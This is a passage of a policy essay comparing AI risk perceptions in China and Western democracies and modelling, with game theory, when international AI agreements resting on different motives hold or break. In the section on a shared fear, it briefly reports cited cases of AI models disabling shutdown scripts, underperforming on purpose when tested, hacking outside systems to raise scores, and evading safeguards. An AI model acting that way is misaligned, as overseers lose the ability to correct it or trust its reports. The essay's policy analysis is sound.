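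A more serious problem with the sample is that, to a considerable extent, it compares American officials with Chinese firms. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine federal documents, above all Biden's order, whereas 115 of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, although two of them graded each overlap separately and discussed their disagreements. The documents date from before mid-2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The weak grade for privacy may also be misleading, because the sample left out China's Personal Information Protection Law.

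The list of risks, adapted from an American database of AI rules called AGORA, matters most. It has no heading for content that threatens a government, so the results could hardly capture the fear that most clearly separates China from the West. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this fear only in their recommendations, where they note that Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive content.

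Two governments may also use the same phrase in passing while agreeing on little else about the risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) used the same database to examine American federal documents from 2020 to January 2026. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly all of the 24 kinds of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned the risk covered it well.

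### Experts and international bodies

An earlier comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), collected public statements by scientists, officials and company heads and found the same extreme fears in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, told the US Senate that a powerful enough AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. Only the Chinese material included concern about content that breaks the Party's limits on speech.

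Wasil and Durgin say that their method was not systematic. It also favoured agreement, because they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their most useful evidence is China's 2024 standard for chatbots, which tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to keep out anything that incites subversion. Its drafters evidently feared both, so an autocracy's concern for its own power need not displace its concern about dangerous AI.

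International bodies agree on a good deal too. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine of them, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Turbov and his colleagues had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but found that they shared aims, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, and differed on methods. For example, to make AI decisions open to challenge, ASEAN requires that citizens be told when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials having the final say.

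These documents are weak evidence about regime type, because most of the bodies have both autocracies and democracies as members. Their texts are compromises, so they probably omit subjects on which the members could not agree. Turbov's list of shared aims does not include elections or political speech.

### Public opinion

Surveys cover many more countries. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares countries' EIU democracy scores with their average answers to a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. People in more democratic countries were less willing to accept AI, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less. The table shows the average change in each answer for each extra point on EIU's ten-point scale.

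| Attitude to AI | No other factors considered | Allowing for income, age, sex and education | Also allowing for knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.044 (not statistically significant) |

Controlling for income, age, sex and education removes roughly half of the link with democracy, and controlling for knowledge of AI shrinks it further. The remaining link is small, as the gap of about six points between France and China on EIU's scale would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness. The sample of 47 countries is also small for the last column, which estimates the effects of 11 factors.

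Still, the link remained when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, when they replaced EIU's scores with those of V-Dem or Freedom House, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions from their rulers may mind opaque machines less. However, the result is a correlation, and people in autocracies may have answered cautiously.

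The first premise is about what governments fear, but the survey supports only a claim about publics. Its questions covered such things as whether people would rely on an AI system's output or share information with it, not protests or rigged elections. A public's trust in AI can even add to its government's fears, because a ruler who worries about uncontrolled speech has more reason to control a chatbot that citizens believe. The survey's pattern would lead us to expect the Chinese public to be relaxed about AI, yet Beijing wrote some of the earliest binding rules on it.

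### A fear that both sides share

The clearest fear that autocracies and democracies share is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against human direction in a way people cannot correct. China's official guidance has covered it at greater length each year.

China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how later versions developed these concerns. Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its proposed remedies, including leaving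 final decisions to people and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Framework 2.0 also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep such knowledge out of training data.

The third version appeared on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats the danger as purely hypothetical. It states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and questions whether people will be able to foresee and control where this leads. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. President Xi Jinping had said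 in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

A week after Framework 3.0, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued an appeal. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises it as a demand for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards in tests and exploiting vulnerabilities, much like the incidents in the Chinese document. Two days later, the heads of major AI firms asked the UN to regulate their technology (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Officials in Beijing and presidents in Europe seem to have been reacting to the same events.

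Some scholars doubt that Beijing is deeply concerned about AI risk. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that Chinese policy follows national development plans and does not reflect Western worries about existential risk. That argument is too strong, since the first framework had already appeared by then, but Chinese officials do put growth first. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority", and none of the three frameworks is binding. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice.

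The frameworks do not appear to be meant mainly for foreign audiences either. Sheehan and Singer found some signs of that aim, such as an official English translation of Framework 2.0. But officials released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, and the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to set its own standards bodies to work. In May 2026 Chinese regulators also issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. On balance the fear looks real, though officials are less willing to slow the industry down because of it.

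The two sides may still mean different things by "human control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, praised Framework 2.0 in comments reported by China Daily for protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer write that in China, human control means the Party's control. An AI system that obeyed a security ministry perfectly would satisfy the Chinese principle, but many citizens of democracies fear their own governments having such a system. Their fear has some basis, since Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems used under different regimes, from the United States to China, and found features that can support authoritarian rule in democracies as well as autocracies.

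### Rival explanations

#### Place in the AI race

In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report that Western leaders see the United States, home to the leading AI firms, as reluctant to address the risks. They also report that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he heard the American president saying that only beating China matters. Norway and Finland, which have no such firms, would lose much less by slowing down. All of these countries are democracies, so regime type cannot explain the division between them.

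A country's position also affects what it fears from rivals. Framework 3.0 lists as one risk of AI that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, an obvious reference to Washington. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A country that led the world in chips and models would have less cause for either fear, whoever governed it. The AI race can also make governments doubt each other's stated fears. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic.

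But the race doesn't explain why China's rules ban content that harms the nation's image. Companies competing with OpenAI gain nothing from having to train their chatbots to give the official account of Chinese history.

#### Income

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, found that nearly all governments there stress development. Few pay much attention to concentrated power, the erosion of democracy or the risks of the most advanced models. Kenya's strategy raises concerns about lost jobs, the power of platforms and "data colonialism", a term for foreign companies extracting a country's data for their own profit. Africa has electoral democracies, military governments and monarchies, so if regime type determined these fears, the strategies should vary more. Morocco, where the king holds the decisive powers, emphasised the risks of advanced AI most.

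Income is hard to separate from regime type in surveys as well. Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in emerging economies accept AI more readily than people in rich ones, and that adding democracy scores to the analysis reduced the gap by 35 to 40%. Richer countries in their sample tend to be more democratic, so which factor matters more cannot be determined from 47 national averages.

#### Which ministry writes the rules

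Officials tend to see new dangers as versions of the ones they already handle. The Cyberspace Administration oversaw online content before it oversaw AI, which may be why its AI rules focus so heavily on content. Biden's order gave much of the work to the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce, and it dealt at length with weapons, cyberattacks and computing power. Stein described this kind of effect when she traced perceived threats to the interests of security agencies.

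However, this explanation only partly competes with the one based on regime type. The Cyberspace Administration is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI because the Party considers online content so important. A democracy could create a similar agency, but its courts would probably limit what the agency could forbid.

#### Who is in office

The United States provides the best test, because its government changed sharply in January 2025 while its wealth and lead in AI did not. The change of party was enough to shift policy on both AI and online speech on Trump's first day, so the fall in America's V-Dem democracy score during 2025 cannot have caused the shift.

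Some fears persisted after the change of administration. Siddiqui and colleagues list several continuities, including export controls on chips and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. The largest early change they saw was in language. Vice-President Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Both parties worried about foreign competition, but misinformation had become a partisan subject.

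China shows the reverse pattern. The same party and leader were in power for all three frameworks, but the passages on loss of control grew longer and more specific. If regime type alone determined fears, those passages should have changed little. The growing abilities of the models are a better explanation.

One American measure does resemble China's approach. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out. The order used public money to influence what chatbots say about politics. But it covers only what the government buys, so a company can still offer the public a chatbot that criticises him.

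### Russia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates

China is only one autocracy, and it is unusually close to the front of the AI race. If regime type matters, other autocracies should share China's political fears even when they are poorer, weaker in AI or governed by a different kind of ruler.

While China was issuing its first three AI rules, Russia issued none like them, relying instead on a national strategy and a voluntary code of ethics that companies began signing in 2021. President Putin did complain in 2023 that Western AI models ignore or "cancel" Russian culture, and he called foreign dominance of the technology dangerous. Even without special rules, the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT frequently refuse to discuss politics. Russian law already provides up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces, which gives companies good reason to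 be careful.

Vietnam, like China, has a ruling communist party, but it is much poorer and has no leading AI company. Its laws also offer an unusually clear test of how the ministry that drafts a law affects its content. The Ministry of Public Security drafted the Cybersecurity Law of 2018, which bans propaganda against the state and online calls for crowds to gather and cause disorder. The Ministry of Science and Technology drafted the AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2025. Most of that law sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for the riskier ones, as the EU's AI Act does, although it also bans fake content that could seriously harm national security. The Cybersecurity Law still limits what companies may publish, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so reading only the AI law could make the fears of Vietnam's rulers seem closer to the EU's than they are.

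The United Arab Emirates, a rich monarchy that wants to lead in AI, appointed an AI minister in 2017. It has been friendly to AI companies, relying on principles and incentives instead of a general AI law. But a 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime makes it an offence to spread false news online, including reports that contradict official announcements. The minimum prison sentence rises from one year to two if the news turns public opinion against the authorities. The law also punishes people who set up bots to spread false news.

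These three countries have little in common economically, and their rulers justify their power in quite different ways. Yet all three punish speech that could turn the public against the state, and their laws for doing so predate any general AI law they have. The countries were chosen for their contrasts, so they are not a random sample, and democracies sometimes use similar tools, as Nepal did when it banned social media. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by income or position in the AI race.

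### How much regime type predicts

The evidence suggests that regime type explains only some of the differences in what governments fear from AI. It predicts fairly well whether a government treats criticism of its rulers, including true criticism, as a danger to the state. It is a poor guide to how much a government worries about AI-enabled weapons, fraud, cyberattacks or loss of control, which depends more on the country's place in the AI race, its income, the party in office and recent incidents. Regime type is a middling guide to fear of deception, since the government of the United States, a democracy, has changed its position on whether foreign disinformation or the government's response to it is the greater threat.

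Even the narrow version may describe something other than fear, because the difference between Chinese and Western rules could come from different limits on rulers with rather similar fears. Democratic leaders also dislike criticism, and some would suppress it if they could, but constitutions, courts and opposition parties usually prevent them. Hungary under Orbán fits this reading, because its government wanted to allow facial recognition at a banned march and had the parliamentary majority to do it.

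Democratic leaders who do not fear criticism have no reason to accept an international rule against it. Those who fear criticism but cannot lawfully suppress it might be tempted by a rule that gave them an excuse to suppress it, and their citizens would be right to be suspicious of that rule.

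## How an agreement can rest on different motives, and what breaks it

Whether China and the Western democracies can bind themselves to common rules on AI depends partly on whether governments must have the same fears to agree on rules. People often make agreements for different reasons, as when the buyer of a house wants somewhere to live and the seller wants money. But a buyer can sue a seller who refuses to hand over the keys, while no court can reliably force a powerful state to keep its word. States' motives therefore affect how long an agreement lasts as well as whether they sign it.

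### Four forms of agreement

Two governments with different fears can reach an agreement in at least four ways.

| Form | What the parties do | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, separate reasons | Each accepts the same rule for reasons of its own | Both require an off-switch on AI systems that run power grids, one to spare the ruling party public anger, the other to protect consumers |
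| Exchange across issues | Each gives way on a subject that matters more to the other | One lets foreign inspectors test its most capable models, and the other relaxes its export controls on chips |
| Reciprocal restraint | Each refrains from what the other fears | One stops using AI to pose as foreign voters, and the other stops using AI to spread calls for protest abroad |
| Joint action against a third party | Both work against somebody they both fear | Their police share evidence about terrorists who are using AI to design a pathogen |

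Lawyers have long relied on people accepting the same rule for different reasons. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles still settle legal disputes by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they cannot agree on an abstract principle, they look for agreement on something more specific. Two judges might both hold that the police need a warrant to search a phone, one because she believes in a natural right to privacy and the other because he wants to deter lazy policing.

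Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), though they applied it to researchers, not states. They wanted to unite people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with people who worry about much more capable future systems. Both groups have reasons to support limits on military AI, measures against AI-enabled disinformation, and more caution in publishing research that others could misuse. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. The disagreement between Beijing and Western capitals about who should rule is certainly intractable. But states, unlike researchers who sign a joint proposal, have to trust one another to obey what they sign.

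*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar case for cooperation between East Asia, Europe and North America. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that Buddhism and Western philosophy can both support human rights even though they differ greatly over the place of human beings in the cosmos. One critic replies that norms with so many justifications may become too "thin" to have any moral content, and another writer acknowledges that they may be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is more robust if several value systems support it, because it can survive when one of them loses followers.

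In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls describes a consensus in which people with conflicting religions and philosophies each find moral grounds in their own doctrine for the same conception of justice. If they only find the arrangement useful, it is a *modus vivendi*, which lasts only as long as circumstances happen to favour it. Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy. Most agreements on AI between unlike regimes would be a *modus vivendi*, since each government mainly wants to protect something of its own. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* disputes Rawls's pessimism about such arrangements, using formal models in which self-interested citizens have reason to keep a democracy going. Whether self-interested states have reason to keep an AI agreement going depends on what they gain from it.

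Trading concessions across issues has a bad reputation because strong countries use it to bully weak ones. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), Tollison and Willett noted that most of the well-known attempts to link issues had this motive, but argued that linkage can also benefit both sides, for the same reason that trade does. Lax and Sebenius, who study negotiation, go further and treat differences between the parties as a source of value. Israel cared more about security in the Sinai and Egypt more about sovereignty, so a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag gave each what it wanted most.

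Lax and Sebenius also show how people can trade on different forecasts. When the seller of a company expects it to grow and the buyer doubts it, the buyer can agree to pay part of the price later, and only if the company grows. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI will become could do something similar. Suppose one government sees a 60% chance that AI systems will soon have some dangerous ability, and another sees a 10% chance. They could agree now on a limit that takes effect only if a joint test finds the ability. If the limit would cost the sceptical government 10 and be worth 10 to the worried one, the sceptic expects to lose 1 and the worried government expects to gain 6. Both would expect to benefit if the worried government paid the sceptic something between 1 and 6. The weakness is that the sceptic signed because it expected the limit never to take effect, so it will be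 most tempted to withdraw if the test finds the ability.

Partners acting together against a third party, such as terrorists, have less reason to betray each other because neither wants the terrorists to succeed, although each may leave the hard work to the other. The difficulty is agreeing on who counts as a terrorist. An autocracy may put dissidents on its list, and a democracy that shared evidence about them would be helping the autocracy suppress its opposition.

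### What there is to share

Suppose an autocracy and a democracy are each running AI-written accounts in the other's language. The democracy's accounts encourage protests, and the autocracy's accounts pose as voters. Each government would lose influence it values at 2 a year by stopping its own accounts, and would gain 5 a year if the other side's accounts stopped. The units are arbitrary and measure only how much each government cares.

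| | The autocracy stops | The autocracy carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The democracy stops | Each gains 3 | The democracy loses 2, the autocracy gains 5 |
| The democracy carries on | The democracy gains 5, the autocracy loses 2 | Neither gains |

Neither government will stop alone, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. If both stop, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. The two governments fear quite different things, but that doesn't change the calculation. Each would do better still if only the other stopped, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

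Now suppose the autocracy asks the democracy to make platforms remove posts that the autocracy calls destabilising, including true ones. This is also worth 5 to the autocracy, but the democracy would lose 8, because it would have to censor its own citizens and probably break its constitution. The autocracy would give up at most 5 in return and the democracy would need at least 8, so no offer would suit both. Adding the rule to the earlier bargain of mutual restraint would not help either, because it would reduce the total gain from 6 to 3, however the two governments divided it.

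A harmful rule can still get into a package when the parties have nothing better to trade. For example, the democracy might want a concession that is worth 12 to it and would leave the autocracy 4 worse off. If the autocracy would accept only the speech rule in return, the democracy would gain 4 overall and the autocracy 1, so both would prefer this deal to none. But if the democracy could instead relax an export control, losing 3 while the autocracy gained 5, the democracy would gain 9 overall and the autocracy would still gain 1. Negotiators who face a demand for censorship should therefore find out what else the other side would accept.

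The figure of 8 also assumes that the democratic government counts the cost to its citizens. A leader who finds the critics a nuisance might put the cost at 3. The speech rule would then appear to leave a gain of 2 to share, but citizens would lose more than the leader recognised. The obvious protection is to publish the terms so that courts and legislatures can object.

### When a bargain enforces itself

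If no court can punish a breach, the main penalty is losing the benefits of the agreement. Whether this deters a government depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A government with a δ of 0.8 values a benefit next year at 80% of the same benefit now.

Suppose both governments in the example will stop cooperating for good after any breach. A government that keeps the bargain gains 3 this year, 3δ next year, 3δ² the year after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A government that breaks it gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. The bargain holds if

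3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4

So both governments will keep their word if they value next year at least 40% as much as this year, which is not a demanding condition. More generally, the weight a government gives next year relative to this year must be at least the cost of its own restraint divided by the benefit it gets from the other side's restraint, which here is 2/5.

Now suppose that the democracy becomes less afraid of fake voters, perhaps because research suggests that they change few minds. The autocracy's restraint is now worth only 3 to the democracy, so keeping the bargain brings 1 a year, and breaking it brings 3 once. The condition becomes

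1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 2/3

A government with a discount factor of 0.5 would have kept the original bargain but will break this one, even though the agreement's text, the autocracy and the cost of restraint have not changed. If the benefit fell to 2, any government that discounts the future at all would break the bargain.

An agreement based on one shared fear usually loses its purpose for both sides at about the same time, so neither minds much if it ends. In a bargain based on two different fears, one fear may fade while the other stays strong. The side that is still afraid can try to save the agreement by offering the other side more. If the autocracy gave the democracy an extra benefit of 1 a year, the democracy would need a factor of only 0.5. But the autocracy would then gain more by cheating, so the factor it needs would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The repaired bargain therefore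 holds if both factors are at least 0.6, which is a lower threshold than two thirds but a higher one than in the original bargain.

An agreement is less likely to break down if each country wants the rule for its own sake. Suppose an off-switch on the power grid costs a country 2 and is worth 3 to that country and 1 to its neighbour. Each country gains by installing one whatever the other does, so if one breaks the rule, the other has no reason to retaliate by endangering its own grid. Such an agreement changes less, since both countries would probably have had the rule anyway, but it may still help them choose compatible standards and reassure companies that foreign competitors face the same costs.

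### Which bargain to make

These examples assume that only one bargain is possible. The political scientist James Fearon objected that real treaties can always be written in many ways, so governments have to choose one version before they can enforce it. His *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models this as two linked stages. In the first, two states each hold out for the version they prefer until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma like the one above.

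The stages pull in opposite directions. Caring about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes the better version more valuable, since a state will enjoy it for longer, and so gives both states more reason to hold out. Take a treaty that produces a gain of 1 a year. One draft gives the autocracy 0.6 and the democracy 0.4, and the other draft does the reverse, so there is a gap of 0.2 between them. Each year without an agreement costs each side 0.1. If neither side gives in at once, Fearon's model puts the average delay at

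delay = gap / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − gap)]

where *r* is the rate at which both states discount the future and *c₁* and *c₂* are their yearly costs of going without an agreement. If they discount by 10% a year, the delay averages two years. If they discount by 5%, it averages four. If the gap between the drafts is also twice as wide, the average delay rises to ten years. Governments that take the long view of AI may therefore be the slowest to agree about it.

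Fearon's analysis also suggests that a government should hide its fears. A state that loses less from having no agreement can wait longer, so it tends to get better terms. An autocracy that admits it is terrified of foreign chatbots shows its rival that it would concede a lot in return for restraint. So it has an incentive to seem calm and to present its own concession as a large sacrifice. Yet the trades Lax and Sebenius describe work only if each side knows what the other cares about. Governments' public statements about AI are thus poor evidence of what they fear, and negotiators may miss bargains that would have suited both sides.

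One reply is that a long delay is still better than no agreement, and that the model exaggerates delay by allowing only two possible drafts. In practice, as Fearon acknowledges, governments can usually find a compromise between two drafts, though getting ministries and interest groups at home to accept each one may be hard. Mediators and technical experts can also help by suggesting versions that neither side has to be seen proposing.

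### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Many political scientists have argued that democracies make better partners. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) explain in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* how this might work in trade. Voters see that prices have risen but can't tell whether the cause is a shock to the world economy or tariffs their government raised to please favoured industries. They may therefore punish an honest government for bad luck. A trade agreement helps such a government show that it is honest, because foreign partners will complain loudly if it raises tariffs. An autocrat who doesn't need to fear voters has less use for such an agreement.

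The data fit this account. Since the Second World War, democracies have been about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements, and pairs of democracies about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. In the model, the chance of an agreement rises when either country becomes more democratic, so a mixed pair of one democracy and one autocracy should fall somewhere in between. But these figures count signed agreements, and countries don't always comply with what they sign. *Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai 2002), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, found that whether two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a mixed pair depends on what the decision-makers want, so institutions alone are not enough to predict more cooperation.

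Autocrats also face consequences at home for breaking promises. A leader who abandons a public commitment can lose the confidence of those who can remove him, whether voters or a politburo. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not control. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. An autocrat faces this kind of discipline when the elite can coordinate against him, the elite minds the broken commitment, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. These conditions fail if he personally controls the security services and appointments. Statistical research on military disputes supports this distinction, finding that democracies were no better at making credible threats than most kinds of autocracy, but were better than regimes built around one person.

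The same seems to be true of treaties. Chyzh (2014) compared how different regimes reach and comply with international agreements, and concluded that the constraints that make promises credible are not unique to democracies. The exception was "bossism", her term for party rule dominated by one person. Research on compliance in particular fields is also mixed. Some of it finds democracies less reliable than other states in honouring alliances or obeying trade rulings, partly because voters object to the burden.

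Even the link between democracy and joining international organisations has weakened. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines membership from 1816 to 2023. Democracies joined more organisations over the whole period, but the link came from the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, when democracy was spreading. It has generally been absent since 2000. If democracies were cooperative by nature, the link should have been more consistent over time.

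Regime type may matter more for what kind of agreement states want. Bae and Moon (2025), in *Regime-type composition of an intergovernmental organisation and dispute settlement mechanisms*, argue from data for 1950 to 2019 that organisations made up mostly of autocracies have little incentive to create strong dispute settlement procedures. Tallberg and Vikberg, in *Autocratic and Democratic Clubs*, argue that states look for partners with the same regime type. An AI agreement between states with different regime types would have to overcome both tendencies and would probably have weaker arbitration than democracies would like.

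The credibility of a promise about AI depends mainly on whether the people who can punish a leader for breaking it care about it. China's senior officials might well be angry with a leader who threw away other countries' promise not to interfere in Chinese politics, but they would have little reason to punish him for secretly breaking China's side of the agreement. American voters might punish a president for allowing AI-made child abuse images, but misinformation has become so partisan that many would applaud a president who abandoned an agreement about it. China's credibility may also be declining, since Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has purged many senior generals, which makes it harder for others in the leadership to restrain him.

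### Changes of leader

A promise made by one leader may not bind the next. Fairley and colleagues list the United States' withdrawals from the World Health Organization, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear agreement. President Trump made all three withdrawals, and earlier presidents had made the commitments.

The risk of a change reduces the value of an agreement even before anyone leaves. Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.9, but thinks there is a one-in-four chance each year that its partner's next leader will renounce the bargain. Its effective factor falls to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. This is enough to sustain the original bargain and barely enough for the weakened one, which needs a factor of at least two thirds. If the chance is one in three, the effective factor is 0.6, and the government will break the weakened bargain itself. So it may cheat because it fears the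 other side will withdraw, and the other side can then cite the cheating as its reason for withdrawing.

Democracies change leaders often but fairly predictably, because everyone knows the date of the next election. Autocracies usually change leaders less often, and outsiders may get no warning. A partner of the United States can plan around the January 2029 inauguration, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows who will follow Xi or when.

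A legislature can help an agreement last by turning it into domestic law, which a new president cannot cancel alone. Different motives can also help, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue about norms. If one party supports a rule on AI fraud to protect pensioners and another supports it to protect banks, either can win an election without endangering the rule. Negotiators can look for subjects with support from both parties. The near-unanimous House of Representatives vote for the Take It Down Act suggests that fake intimate images are one such subject, while election misinformation is not.

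### Cheating that nobody sees

The calculations so far assume that everyone notices a breach within a year. In Fearon's model, a cheat keeps collecting the larger gain until the other side responds. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would keep the original bargain unless it expected to get away with cheating for more than about 8.7 years. After its fear had faded, it would be tempted to cheat if it expected to get away with it for 3.8 years. An agreement that is losing its value to one side therefore needs better monitoring than it did when it was new.

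A cheat often knows only that it might be caught at any time. With the same factor of 0.9, the original bargain holds if the chance of discovery is at least about 7% a year, and the weakened bargain holds if it is at least about 22%. These thresholds are encouragingly low, but they assume that discovery always leads to permanent retaliation, which is a lot to expect when the evidence is doubtful.

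With AI, evidence of a breach will often be unclear. To respond to a breach, a government has to notice that something happened, find out who did it, and convince others without revealing how it knows. A flood of fake accounts in an election campaign may come from a foreign ministry, a contractor the ministry can disown, or a scammer who only wants money. If a state blames a foreign government for a scammer's work, it could end an agreement that the other government had kept.

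Governments can guard against mistakes by suspending cooperation for a time instead of ending it, but this weakens the penalty. If a breach suspends the agreement for one year, a government needs a discount factor of at least two thirds to keep the original bargain, compared with 0.4 if a breach ends the agreement. A one-year suspension is never enough to sustain the weakened bargain, because a government that cheats gains 2 at once and loses only 1 a year later. Even a government with a factor of 0.9 would keep that bargain only if it expected a suspension of at least three years.

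Another answer is to make each state responsible for anything sent from its territory, whoever sent it. The victim would then not have to prove that officials ordered it. A state that already controls its internet closely could accept this fairly easily, but a democracy could not, because it would have to answer for a private citizen in Ohio who uses a chatbot to write appeals to Chinese workers. To comply, it would have to censor that citizen, which returns the negotiators to the rule with a burden of 8 and a benefit of 5.

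Rules that outsiders can check are better. Anybody can test whether a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but only people with access to a company's laboratory can test a model it has trained and kept private. Satellites made arms treaties possible by letting each superpower count the other's missiles, and new ways to measure what data centres are doing might have a similar effect on AI. Until then, some of the most dangerous conduct will be the hardest to include in an agreement.

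Fearon argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect cheating to go undetected. They may refuse to talk, or they may concede whatever the other side wants because they don't intend to comply. So carefully negotiated agreements tend to be on subjects where enforcement was already feasible, and we can infer little from their success about subjects where it isn't. We should be suspicious of a quick and friendly agreement about something nobody can check.

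### One text, two readings

The parties may also sign the same words and mean different things by them. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech". Abstract agreements help people write a constitution because everyone can accept the phrase, and the country's courts can later decide what it means. States have no court that all of them will obey, so each will usually apply its own interpretation.

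The AI principles that governments and institutes have published show how easy it is to agree on abstractions. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", to which few Western drafters would object. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite this overlap as grounds for optimism, but add that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently in practice, as Beijing and Western governments may do with "human control". In *Negotiating the Spirit of the Deal*, Lax and Sebenius likewise warn business negotiators that two companies can agree on every term on paper and still have very different expectations of what they have agreed to do.

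Differences like these may do more damage than open disagreement. Suppose two governments promise to "combat harmful disinformation". The autocracy deletes reports of a protest and asks the democracy to do the same. The democracy refuses, and each believes the other has broken its word. By the earlier arithmetic, cooperation then ends, although neither was trying to cheat.

Stix and Maas propose that the parties agree on actions. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, but compliance can be checked if a certification scheme lists the tests a product must pass. They call an agreement that stops at vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it produces no policy and discourages the parties from arguing about their differences. In the disinformation case, the governments could promise to help each other remove fake emergency announcements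 that impersonate officials, and define "emergency announcement" and "impersonate". Each would still have its own reasons for agreeing, but neither could use the text to demand the removal of a news report.

Precise rules also have a weakness, which Stix and Maas also point out. When technology changes, parties who never discussed their reasons for a rule may disagree about how to update it. Suppose the two governments have banned cloned voices of officials, and software then appears that can hold a live video conversation while posing as a minister. Both will want to extend the ban, but the democracy might exempt satire, while the autocracy might include any unflattering imitation of its leader. Their different motives did not matter while the rule fitted the technology, but now the governments have to negotiate over them.

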